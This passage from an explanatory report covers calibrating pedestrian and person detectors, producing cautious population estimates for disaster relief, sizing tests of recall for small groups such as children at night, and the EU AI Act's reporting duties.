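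The loss in that first step compares only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so three boxes on trees satisfy it in an image of three people. The later steps are meant to catch such errors by checking where the boxes are.

The guarantee is also an average over images, and images with nobody in them count as zero loss. This makes little difference when most images contain something to detect, but it would be disastrous for a drone search, where few do. If 100 of 10,000 photographs contain one person each, software that never reports anyone has an average loss of 1% and meets a 5% target. The developer should therefore calibrate only on images that contain people. Averaging over images does have an advantage. People in the same photograph share its light and distance, so 199 people from one street corner are not 199 independent pieces of evidence.

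Widening the boxes creates another difficulty, because the loss can rise as the system becomes more cautious. A lower threshold may add a box that the evaluator matches to a person in place of one that covered the person better. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail completely when losses rise in this way. Their remedy, which Andéol and colleagues adapt, replaces each loss with its highest value at that threshold or any lower one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a less cautious version that applies the same step to the average loss, but guarantees the target only as the calibration set grows very large.

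*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) ranks the boxes by confidence and keeps the shortest list that the calibration data support as safe. An object counts as covered if one box of the right category covers a fixed share of it, such as half. This criterion is closer to what a driver or searcher needs, since a loose box around a person is enough.

### Night, snow and a new city

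All these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that if a new case were shuffled in among them, nothing would show which one was new. This assumption fails when a detector calibrated on clear days is used at night, in snow, or in a city where people dress differently or the camera is mounted higher.

Taylor and colleagues set a threshold that allowed a miss rate of 20% for vehicles, two-wheelers and people on clear days. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. In a smaller collection of bad-weather photographs, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% in fog and exceeded the allowed miss rate in 98% of 200 random splits.

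If developers know how the mix of conditions will change, they can weight the calibration cases to match. Suppose a calibration set has 900 people by day and 100 at night, and at a given threshold the system misses 27 of the day group and 20 of the night group. The rule gives 48/1,001, or 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. If half the people the car meets will be out at night, each night case should count five times and each day case 0.56 times. The weighted miss rate is then about 12%, and the threshold fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with such weighting, provided that the relation between an image and who is really in it stays the same. Weights cannot help with snow if the calibration set contains no snow. For arbitrary changes there is only a bound, which loosens as the new cases differ more from the calibration cases, by an amount that developers usually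 cannot measure.

The alternative, a separate threshold for each condition, brought Taylor and colleagues' miss rates back within 20%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in the bad-weather photographs and 43 to 117 at night. A car cannot brake for 117 false alarms in one image, so at night a system like this one needs a slower car or another sensor more than a lower threshold. The system also has to detect which condition applies, and software meant to identify the weather from the camera image could not pick out fog.

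When Taylor and colleagues fixed the cost ratio between misses and false alarms instead of the miss rate, separate thresholds barely changed the total harm, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. A cap on the miss rate keeps misses as rare at night as by day, however many false alarms result. With a fixed ratio, the threshold is lowered only until each extra person found adds too many false alarms. Someone who chooses thresholds by condition must therefore believe that people out at night are owed the same chance of detection as people out by day, or that the ratio was too low.

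### One threshold for every group

A detector can rarely identify someone as a child or a wheelchair user before it has found them, so the practical choice is a single threshold low enough for the group it finds least often. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that calculating a threshold for each group separately and then using the lowest keeps the guarantee.

Suppose the target for the 100 people in the earlier table is a miss rate of at most 25% in each group, calculated after adding one to both the number of misses and the group size. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 8 of 80 adults, which gives 9/81, or 11%, and meets the target. It also misses 8 of 20 children, which gives 9/21, or 43%, and does not. At 0.2 it misses 4 children, which gives 5/21, or 24%. The system therefore uses 0.2 for everyone, which adds 76 false alarms but also finds four more adults. Lowering the threshold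 cannot reduce any group's recall, unlike methods that close the gap by missing more adults.

The rule needs at least 19 people from each group for a 5% target and at least 99 for a 1% target. At those minimums, it allows no misses. Brandão's filtered test set had about 41 boxes showing children, so a 5% target would allow one miss, and the second-lowest score among the children would set the threshold for the whole system. If an annotator mistook a statue for a child, that one error could put the threshold near zero.

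The same result occurs when the detector often proposes no box for members of a group. If it proposes nothing for 10% of wheelchair users, no threshold can meet a target miss rate of 5%, and the rule falls back on reporting every box. False alarms then multiply, and the group's miss rate still exceeds the target. The developer should instead set the threshold using the other groups and the wheelchair users who do have boxes, and treat the missing boxes as a fault in the detector.

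## Counting people when an undercount is worse than an overcount

A relief agency that needs only a count for a camp or a flooded district can use software that predicts the number directly from an image or from data about the area, without drawing a box around each person. The loss function that developers choose for training still determines how heavily each kind of error is penalized, and the usual choice penalizes undercounts and overcounts equally.

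### From an average to a safe figure

The usual choice is squared error, (y − r)², where y is the number of people present and r is the number the software reports. Averaged over all the values y could take, this loss changes with r at a rate of 2 × (r − average of y), so it is lowest when r equals the average. Average absolute error, where the loss is |y − r|, is lowest when r equals the median, as *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains. Both losses are the same whether the software reports ten people too few or ten too many.

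Now let each person left out of the report cost c_under and each extra person cost c_over. Raising the report from r to r + 1 saves c_under if more than r people are present and wastes c_over if not. The increase is worthwhile as long as

P(more than r people) × c_under > P(at most r people) × c_over

so the best report is the smallest r for which

P(at most r people) ≥ c_under / (c_under + c_over)

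Statisticians call this r a quantile. If an undercount is nine times as bad as an overcount, the fraction is 9/10 and the agency should report the 90th percentile, a number that the true count exceeds at most one time in ten. Newsagents can use the same rule to decide how many papers to order when unsold copies are worthless. Another place on a rescue boat is worth adding if the chance that somebody needs it is above 1/10, the same as the detection threshold when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

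To train software to report a quantile, developers replace squared error with the pinball loss:

if y > r: loss = c_under × (y − r)
otherwise: loss = c_over × (r − y)

Counting software can be trained with a loss function that gives each missed person more weight than each extra person counted. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) calls this the asymmetric piecewise linear function, and *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) also lists the names tick loss and quantile loss. If the weights are 9 for a missed person and 1 for an extra person, and 100 people are present, a count of 90 has a loss of 90 and a count of 110 has a loss of 10. During training, each scene with too low a count pushes the software's output up nine times as hard as a scene with too high a count pushes it down, so the output settles where about nine counts are too high for every one that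 is too low.

Developers need to use the same loss when they compare models, because squared error penalizes a good estimate of the 90th percentile for differing from the average. They can also use held-back scenes to correct the model's reports. For example, they can take 99 scenes, subtract the reported count from the true count in each, and add the 90th smallest difference to every later report. The next true count then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the corrected report, by the ranking argument behind conformal risk control, provided that the new scene comes from the same source as the held-back ones.

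### Ten people in a flooded house

Suppose ten people live in a house in a flooded district, and 80% of the district's residents have left. On average, two people are still in the house. If each person decided independently whether to leave, the chance that at most three remain is 88% and the chance that at most four remain is 97%, so the 90th percentile is 4. If the household leaves or stays together, there is an 80% chance that the house is empty and a 20% chance that all ten are inside, so the 90th percentile is 10.

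The table gives the average cost of sending a boat with a given number of places, counting 1 for each empty place and 9 for each person left behind.

| Places on the boat | Each person decides alone | Household decides together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |

The average is two people whether household members move together or separately, so a planner with only the average cannot tell which boat to send. Households with children or an elderly relative probably tend to move together, so the larger boat is the better guess.

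Weighting squared errors nine times as heavily for undercounts as for overcounts gives an expectile, not the 90th percentile. For the household that decides together, the expectile is about 6.9, so a boat with seven places would leave three people behind whenever they were home.

Adding up the safe figures for individual houses gives too high a figure for the whole district. If the district has 100 such houses, the average number of people remaining is 200. The 90th percentile for the district is about 216 if people decide alone and 250 if households decide together, because houses where more people stayed are partly offset by houses where fewer did. Adding up the 100 safe figures would give 400 or 1,000, respectively. The 80% estimate of the share who left may also be wrong, and that error would affect every house in the same direction. If the true share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%,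 the average number remaining could be anywhere from 100 to 300, and adding more houses does not narrow that range in percentage terms.

### Correcting a count for missed people

A count from a detector is too low if the detector misses people, and dividing the number of people found by the recall corrects for this. The recall must be right for the people in the scene, though. Suppose evaluators test a detector on 200 adults and 50 children, and it finds 190 of the adults (0.95) and 37 of the children (0.74). The pooled recall is 227/250, or 0.908. Aid workers then use the detector in a shelter with 50 adults and 200 children, where on average it finds 47.5 adults and 148 children:

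pooled correction: 195.5 / 0.908 ≈ 215
correction by group: 47.5 / 0.95 + 148 / 0.74 = 50 + 200 = 250

The pooled correction leaves out 35 of the 250 people because the test contained mostly adults and the shelter contains mostly children. In a shelter with 250 adults and no children, it would overcount, giving about 262.

Correcting by group requires sorting the people found into adults and children, but rough sorting is enough. If the software labels 15 of the 148 children as adults, the corrected total is still about 246. Without any sorting, an agency can get a range by dividing the number of people found by each group's recall. The total is about 206 if all 195.5 people found are adults and 264 if all are children, so 264 is the cautious figure.

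The child recall of 0.74 comes from only 50 children. If the true recall were 0.64, finding 148 children would mean that about 231 were present. Capture-recapture can estimate recall where no ground truth exists, but the estimate is usually too high. Dividing by recall also can't correct a group's count when the detector finds none of its members. If a shelter has three wheelchair users and the detector finds each with a probability of 0.5, there is a one in eight chance that it finds none and the corrected count is still zero.

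### Rural people on population maps

In much of the world, aid planners start from a gridded population map, which divides a country into squares 100 metres or a kilometre wide and estimates how many people live in each. *Open Data Aiding Relief Efforts in Nepal and Tibet* (O'Riordan, 2026) reports that after mudflows in Nepal in 2026, UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, estimated how many people were exposed using data from WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton. Mapmakers usually spread census totals for whole districts over the squares using satellite data on buildings, water and night-time lights, so the maps carry over any errors in the census. Espey, Tatem and Thomson (2025) warned that fewer countries had completed a census in recent years and that some censuses undercount certain groups.

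Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, compared five such maps with dam authorities' counts of the people resettled before reservoirs flooded their land. The researchers added up the people that each map placed in the area of 307 future reservoirs in 35 countries, five to nine years before the dams were finished. The maps showed 53% to 84% fewer people than the authorities had reported. WorldPop's map came closest to the reported numbers, and its shortfall shrank from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010.

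The study led to headlines about billions of uncounted people, a claim other specialists dispute. Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who include several of the maps' producers, replied that the maps treat lakes and reservoirs as if they had always been there. A map for 2000 can therefore show nobody in a valley that a dam flooded in 2008, even though the census counted the villagers and the map places them nearby. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs.

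Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, raise three further problems. Some residents may have left long before the dates on the maps, since one German reservoir took almost 30 years to complete and people sold their homes early on. Another reservoir displaced only about 13 people, so miscounting by six gives an error of nearly 50%. China accounts for 203 of the 307 areas, and without it the shortfall in the GRUMP map falls from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's rises from 53% to 71%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues have since added a note to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, accepting that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

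The dam records therefore don't show that half of the world's rural people are missing from population totals, and reservoirs are an unusually hard test because of how the maps treat water. But even if a district's total is right, it won't help a helicopter crew if the map puts a village's residents in the nearest town. Other evidence suggests that such misplacement is common. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found that GHS-POP, one of the five maps, overestimates the population of city centres and underestimates that of outlying areas. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) found that, in one rural area, two older settlement maps contained 4% and 6% of the buildings, while a newer map made from sharper images contained 84%.

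*Advances in Small Area Population Estimation* (Lazar, Boo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in cities. In a sample of slums in eight large cities, population maps showed 48% of the true population on average, ranging from 8% to 147%. Other researchers found that the maps captured only 11% to 39% of slum residents in Nigeria, Kenya and Namibia. One cause is that the maps use squares 100 metres wide, which can combine a slum with the area around it. Another is that modellers have few ground counts from slums to train on.

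An undercount can also make a service look better than it is. If a clinic vaccinates 900 children and the map shows 1,000 in the area, coverage appears to be 90%. If 1,500 children actually live there, coverage is 60%, and 600 children are unvaccinated rather than 100. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* notes this risk and adds that underestimating the population makes infection rates look too high, which could attract help to the area for the wrong reason.

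### Counting tents from above

Census-based maps are of little use in a new refugee camp. Checchi, Stewart and colleagues (2013), in *Validity and feasibility of a satellite imagery-based method for rapid estimation*, tested an alternative on 11 sites with reliable population figures. Two analysts marked every dwelling on a satellite image by eye, and the researchers multiplied the average of their counts by the number of people per dwelling given in published reports. The table shows six of the sites and the total for all 11.

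| Site | Estimate | People present | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakuma, Kenya | 88,457 | 90,457 | −2% |
| Breidjing, Chad | 34,896 | 26,770 | +30% |
| Mugunga III, DR Congo | 2,986 | 1,969 | +52% |
| Sherkole, Ethiopia | 8,355 | 13,958 | −40% |
| Champs-de-Mars, Haiti | 12,513 | 23,214 | −46% |
| Delmas 24 and nearby, Haiti | 20,612 | 39,349 | −48% |
| All 11 sites | 231,392 | 254,271 | −9% |

In Sherkole, the researchers had found only one report on how many people shared a dwelling, and its figure was implausibly low. At the two Haitian sites, settled after the 2010 earthquake, tents and roofs ran together. Analysts marked an average of 2,361 dwellings at Champs-de-Mars, where census teams on the ground had counted 4,542 shelters. At Delmas 24, one analyst marked 2,929 dwellings and the other 4,849, the largest disagreement at any site. The census teams had counted 8,565. Disagreement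 between analysts can warn of a bad count, but close agreement does not rule one out. At Champs-de-Mars, the analysts differed by only 15%, less than at a camp in Chad where the estimate was 20% too high.

Hadzic, Christie and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Displaced Populations from Overhead*, trained a neural network to estimate population directly from drone photographs of the refugee camps in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Its average error on images held back from training was 7%, much lower than for estimates made by eye. But the network was trained on population data from the same group of camps, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would perform in another country. The 7% also combines overcounts and undercounts, so an agency cannot tell from it how often relying on the network would leave people without supplies.

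### People without phones

Phone data can show where people have gone within days of a disaster, and the 80% in the flooded district could come from a phone company. Armed forces have also used phone data to estimate how many residents remain near the target of an air strike. But people without phones may be less able to leave. Suppose 70 of every 100 residents carry phones and 80% of those have left, while only half of the 30 without phones could leave. Then 29 people remain, but applying the 80% to all 100 residents gives 20. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) warns that such estimates may underrepresent elderly, rural and low-income people, but notes that broad measures of movement have held up in some places despite unequal phone ownership.

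The size of the problem depends on the data source. Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026), in *One country, multiple portraits*, compared two sources with the census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Facebook's data covered large and small places about equally, while data that the company Veraset collects from many apps covered larger, wealthier and better-connected places more fully. Veraset's coverage rose with population to the power 0.35, so a municipality with ten times as many people typically had about 2.2 times the coverage. A multiplier that gave the right total in the larger municipality would give only about 45% of the true total in the smaller one.

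Cabrera and colleagues also found that neighbouring municipalities tend to have similar errors, especially in the Veraset data. An agency that adds up several poor rural municipalities therefore can't assume that their errors will cancel out. But this similarity can help correct the errors, because models predicted a municipality's error better when they included the errors of its neighbours.

### What goes wrong with padding every estimate

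Since undercounts are worse, an agency might add a fixed margin to every estimate, but this can leave some sites short of supplies even when the total is right. In the satellite test, adding 10% to each of the 11 estimates brings the total to 254,531, almost exactly the 254,271 people present. But the two Haitian sites would receive supplies for about 36,400 of their 62,600 people, while Breidjing, with 26,800 people, would receive supplies for 38,400. Covering everyone in Delmas 24 would require a 91% margin, and the 11 sites together would then receive supplies for about 187,000 more people than were present.

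Registers can also overcount people, and when they do, padding them makes the error worse. In 2018, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR, 2018) and the Ugandan government checked the identities of the 1,444,856 refugees on Uganda's register and could verify 1,092,213, which is 24% fewer. Relatives said that some of the rest had gone home and that they did not know where others were. Some people had registered more than once, and families could register the same child repeatedly to receive more assistance because officials did not fingerprint children under five. At the peak, the camps took in up to 8,000 people a day, which overwhelmed the registration system.

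The excess varied widely between settlements. In the Imvepi settlement, officials verified 53,856 of 127,325 registered refugees, a drop of 58%, according to Daily Monitor's *Government UN probe finds inflated refugee figures*. *Implications of the refugee biometric registration for response planning and financing*, from the Ugandan policy institute EPRC, places the largest gaps in a few northern settlements. If donors had cut every settlement's figure by 24%, Imvepi would still have received supplies for about 42,000 people too many, and the other settlements together would have been short by the same number.

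Donors also learn to cut estimates when agencies pad them. *According to need?*, a 2003 study by Darcy and Hofmann, found that donors were sceptical of aid agencies' assessments, which agencies typically carried out to support requests for money. ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations, notes that agencies still have their own methods and incentives for counting the people they reach. Suppose that a field office adds 20% to an estimate of 10,000 people, and that the country office and headquarters each add another 20%, bringing it to 17,280. A donor who has learned to expect this cuts the figure by 42% and funds about 10,000 people. If another agency submits an honest estimate of 10,000, the same cut leaves 4,200 people without funding.

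### Publishing two numbers

An agency can avoid this by publishing its central estimate and its upper bound separately, with the probability that the true number exceeds the bound. Donors then don't have to guess the margin. Each user can also pick the figure that suits the decision, since sending a boat that is too small and sending too many blankets have quite different consequences. Lazar and colleagues recommend using the upper end of the range to plan health campaigns, so that each area receives enough supplies. A planner adding up a country's population needs the central estimates instead.

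A planner most needs both the central estimate and the 90th percentile when supplies are short. Suppose two camps each have a central estimate of 10,000 people, with 90th percentiles of 11,000 for camp A and 15,000 for camp B, and there are 22,000 rations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the fewest people go without on average when both camps have the same chance of running out. The planner therefore gives each camp 10,000 rations and divides the remaining 2,000 in proportion to the gaps between the central estimates and the 90th percentiles, which are 1,000 for camp A and 5,000 for camp B.

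| Basis for dividing the rations | Camp A | Camp B | People without a ration, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates only | 11,000 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| Upper bounds only | 9,308 | 12,692 | 1,340 |
| Both | 10,333 | 11,667 | 1,040 |

Dividing by upper bounds alone is worse than ignoring uncertainty altogether, because it takes rations from camp A that its residents will probably need.

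The people who compile the figures often know how uncertain the figures are. The historian Joel Glasman, speaking on the podcast Trumanitarian, described field staff who talk openly about extrapolating to areas they could not reach, while the UN's combined totals look precise. Ranges are harder to combine than central estimates, because the upper bound for a country is not the sum of the upper bounds for its districts, just as the 100 flooded houses did not need 1,000 places. Whoever holds the detailed data therefore has to calculate a separate bound for each level at which people will use the figures. WorldPop says that recent models do quantify the uncertainty in their estimates.

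An upper bound needs checking too, because it covers only the errors that the modellers allowed for. Lazar and colleagues describe a comparison of model estimates for Zambia in 2019 with the 2022 census. The census count fell inside the model's 95% range in only 64% of districts and 52% of wards, the smallest areas compared. In five of the ten provinces, the count was below the range, partly because the model had probably put residents in buildings where nobody lives. Population change over the three years also makes the comparison less exact. For Zambia's provinces, the upper bound was high enough, but planning for it would have wasted resources. In a slum where the model's estimate is a third of the true population, however, an upper bound 50% above the estimate would still leave out half of the residents.

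## Testing recall for small groups

A population total can be right even when it leaves out half the people in a slum, and a detector's overall recall can likewise be high when its recall for a small group is low. Whoever decides whether to release a detector needs its recall for each group, each condition and each combination of the two, because a detector can do fairly well with children and fairly well at night but badly with children at night. The table shows such a report, with invented figures, at the threshold the system will use.

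| People in the test | Present | Missed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,360 | 248 | 92.6% | 91.7–93.5% |
| All children | 360 | 48 | 86.7% | 82.8–89.8% |
| Everyone at night | 1,060 | 118 | 88.9% | 86.8–90.6% |
| Adults by day | 2,000 | 100 | 95.0% | 94.0–95.9% |
| Adults at night | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0% | 88.0–91.7% |
| Children by day | 300 | 30 | 90.0% | 86.1–92.9% |
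| Children at night | 60 | 18 | 70.0% | 57.5–80.1% |

Worst-group recall is 70% when the results are split by age and lighting together. Splitting them by each one separately would give 87%. The interval for each figure shows how far chance could have moved it. If testers repeated the test many times with new people, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

Developers should choose the threshold on other images before the test, or recall will look better than it is.

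### How many people a test needs

If a detector's true miss rate is m, the chance that it finds every one of n children is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So a test with no misses among n children shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/n. A test of 30 children with no misses shows only that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 children with no misses, 473 with one miss, or 628 with two.

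A test on 300 people is also hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will miss at least one of the 300, and so fail, about 78% of the time. Developers who want a good detector to pass should plan a larger test that allows a few misses. They have to fix its size in advance, because a tester who keeps adding people until the result looks good will pass some detectors that should fail.

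When there are k misses among n people, the Wilson interval gives the limits for the miss rate:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

In the audit of pedestrian detectors by Li and colleagues, two detectors each missed 33.8% of the children photographed at night, which fits 24 misses among 71 children. The formula gives (25.92 ± 8.05) / 74.84, so each detector's true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 24% to 45%. The more familiar formula, the miss rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a similar range here, but it gives 0% to 0% whenever a test has no misses, however few people were in it.

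Li and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the software, but it doesn't narrow the interval, because all ten runs use the same children.

Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. If the true miss rates are a and b, the number needed in each group is about

7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

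The 7.85 in the formula gives the test an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't. For miss rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 683, so a tester should plan for about 690 people per group. With 100 people per group, the test would find the gap only about 19% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" from a small test is therefore very weak evidence that a detector misses people in both groups at the same rate.

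Adding more adults to the test helps only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number of adults, the same formula requires about 400 children to tell a 15% miss rate from a 10% one. With 71 children and a 10% miss rate for adults, the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more.

These numbers assume that each person is an independent piece of evidence, but people in the same photograph are not independent. If each image contains k people and their chances of being missed have a correlation of r, the tester needs 1 + (k − 1) × r times as many people. With five people per image and a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs 2.2 times as many, so 690 becomes about 1,520. Testers can account for this by calculating the interval from whole images or streets instead of individual people.

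### Many groups at once

When a report lists recall for many groups, at least one is likely to look bad by chance. Suppose ten groups of 50 people each have a true recall of 90%. The lowest of the ten measured recalls will be about 83% on average, even though the detector works equally well for every group. The report should therefore give worst-group recall its own confidence interval, and the tester should check that group on new images before anyone redesigns the detector around it.

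If a tester wants to be 95% sure that the upper limits on the miss rate hold for all 20 groups at once, the limit for a group with no misses becomes 6/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of people tested in that group. Showing a miss rate below 1% then takes 600 people in each group.

Statisticians often stabilize estimates for small groups by using data from larger ones. A simple version adds 20 imaginary people, missed at the overall rate of 10%, to every group. The 24 misses among 71 children become 26 among 91, or 29%. If a detector misses three of five wheelchair users, the adjusted figure is five of 25, or 20%. This makes the figures less erratic, but it assumes that a small group resembles everybody else, which is what the test was supposed to check. I would be reluctant to release a detector based on the adjusted figure alone.

 

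### When the test is very large

A very large test set has the opposite problem, because almost any difference between groups becomes statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared 194,909 pedestrians by posture, and about a quarter of them had a bent elbow. With groups that large, miss rates of 10% and 10.5% differ significantly even at the strict 1% level they used. Their significance test also treats pedestrians as independent, although each image contains 5.6 of them on average, so it somewhat overstates how certain the differences are.

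They therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a gap that doesn't depend on how many people were tested:

h = 2 × arcsin(√a) − 2 × arcsin(√b)

The angles are in radians. For miss rates of 10.5% and 10%, h is 0.016, and for 15% and 10% it is 0.15. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe anything from 0.2 up as medium to high.

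The convention is a poor guide to safety. A group missed 15% of the time instead of 10% has 50% more misses, yet the gap falls short of "small". The same five-point gap also gives an h of 0.29 between 1% and 6% but only 0.10 between 45% and 50%. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors in that study, missed people with straight arms about 0.5 points more often than people with a bent elbow when every box counted. That gives an h of only about 0.05, but it means about 730 extra misses among the 145,600 people with straight arms. Khoshkdahan and colleagues similarly argue that small biases matter because so many cars will carry these detectors. A report can avoid this problem by giving the gap in points, the h and the number of extra people missed.

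A gap can also come from another difference between the groups, such as their size in the image. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests on people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every gap still favored the same group, and the average gaps across detectors changed by less than 1.5 points. They call the effect of size negligible, though the gap between people seen from the front and from the side was originally only 3 points and changed by 1.2. Comparing people of equal size helps developers find the cause of a gap, but a release decision also needs the unadjusted figures, which count children the detector misses because they are small.

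### Fairness measures that need false alarms

Li and colleagues considered three common fairness measures, and only one result survived. The statistical parity difference compares the share of each group that the system reports. Since everyone in the labelled data is a real person, that share is simply recall, and the measure equals the recall gap. The average odds difference is the average of two gaps, one in recall and one in the false alarm rate:

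½ × (|gap in recall| + |gap in false alarm rate|)

This measure works in medicine because a healthy patient whom the software wrongly flags has an age and a sex. A person detector's false alarms belong to no group, so nobody can calculate the gap in false alarm rates. If an evaluator assigned both groups the same false alarm rate, that gap would be zero and the measure would halve. The 30-point recall gap in the table of 100 people would become 15 points, even though the detector missed the same people.

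Each false alarm has a time, a place and a camera, so a test report can give false alarms per 1,000 images by day and by night, next to recall for the same conditions. These two figures are enough to apply a cost ratio in each condition.

### Weighting misses by consequence

Plain recall counts a pedestrian 80 metres away on the far pavement the same as one in the lane just ahead. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and firm braking, needs about 21 metres to stop. If it misses someone 80 metres ahead, it has about four seconds to find them in later frames and still stop in time, but at 25 metres it has only 0.3 seconds. A severity-weighted metric gives more weight to people the car has less time to detect, and divides the total weight of the people missed by the total weight of everyone present.

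In the invented example below, each nearby person in the car's lane has a weight of 20, and everyone else has a weight of 1.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, close by in the lane | 1 of 90 | 3 of 10 |
| Missed elsewhere | 81 of 810 | 9 of 90 |
| Plain miss rate | 9.1% | 12.0% |
| Weighted miss rate | 3.9% | 23.8% |

The gap is a modest 3 points in the plain figures, but the weighted figures show that the detector misses children where it matters most. If the evaluator pools everyone, however, the weighted miss rate is 5.9%, lower than the plain 9.4%, so weighting makes the detector look better. Weighting shows the problem only if the report also splits the results by group.

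Weights based on where people are now, or on how an average adult moves, also undervalue misses of children and wheelchair users, because a child on the pavement may run into the road and a wheelchair user may need longer to get out of it. Some evaluators instead run the car's planning software twice, once with people's true positions and once with the detector's, and count a miss only if the car would drive differently. The score then reflects how the car would behave, but it ignores a missed child if the car was already stopping for a red light.

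Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 children above, that is 290² / 4,090, or about 21. Three misses among ten children in the lane could reflect a true miss rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. The weighted score is worth having, but it can't replace plain recall for a small group.

### Finding enough rare cases

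Ordinary driving footage contains few of the people testers most need. Li and colleagues labelled the age of 20,115 people, of whom 591 were children, about 71 of them at night. Finding 690 children at night in the same way would take about 81,000 images instead of 8,311. They also found too few images of fog or snow to test either. They had only 277 images of rain and could not determine the weather in another 1,856.

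Testers can collect more examples of a rare group by filming where it is common, such as near schools in winter, when children walk home in the dark. Recall for children is then valid for similar scenes, but overall recall on the enlarged test means little until testers weight each group back to its normal share. Children outside schools may also walk in groups and wear uniforms, unlike a child alone on a country road. Ten schools with 30 children each are much better evidence than one school with 300. If testers use a detector to find children in existing footage, the test will leave out the children that the detector misses.

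Staged tests can supply any combination on demand, including some too dangerous to wait for, but repeating the same setup adds little information about other cases. If a car detects the same dummy in all 300 runs, the 3/n rule implies that the miss rate for that dummy, in that coat and on that road, is probably below 1%. The result is much weaker evidence about children in general. The wheelchair footage from the Montréal car park has the same limitation. Testers learn more from a fixed number of runs if they vary the person, clothing, position and lighting.

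Simulation can supply any number of test cases, but the resulting intervals are misleading. A test on 100,000 rendered children gives a very narrow interval for recall on rendered children, not real ones. Li and colleagues considered generating images of rare conditions but decided against it because such images can look unnatural. One way to check a simulator is to recreate real test scenes in it and compare the detector's recall on both. If a detector missed 24 of 71 real children but only 10 of their 71 rendered copies, the simulator would be understating the miss rate by about 20 points, and nobody should use it to show that the detector is safe for children. Developers could still use it to find which changes in light or distance cause misses, then test those changes with real people.

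Developers also want rare images for training, but a detector's performance on images it trained on is little guide to how well it will detect new people. With only 71 children photographed at night, splitting them between training and testing leaves too few for either. Testing should probably take priority, because without it nobody can tell whether the extra training images helped.

### What the EU AI Act requires

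The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, will require some developers to report results by group. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 13*, the provider of a "high-risk" system must supply instructions that give, "when appropriate", the system's performance on the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used. Annex IV lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain. The Commission's copy of it requires degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups, without the words "when appropriate". The adopted version (European Union, 2024) also requires the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

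These provisions don't set a minimum recall or a minimum number of people to test on, or require confidence intervals. A provider could report 100% recall for children after testing on ten of them, although the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. It is also unclear whether a car's detector is "intended to be used" on passers-by.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards that would explain how to comply are also late. The European Parliament's *AI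 Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management.

Even after 2028, the Act will not directly govern most of the detectors discussed here. Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, where sector rules apply instead and are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements over time. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to Section B, which affects detectors that protect workers near robots. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Military systems are outside the Act. Software that helps a rescue service decide where to send teams may be covered directly, because Annex III includes systems used to dispatch emergency services.

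The amendment also affects how testers label groups. It lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias, and extends this permission to other AI systems. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A developer who deletes the group labels after fixing one version of a detector may therefore have to collect them again to check the next.

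## Running the system with people and other sensors

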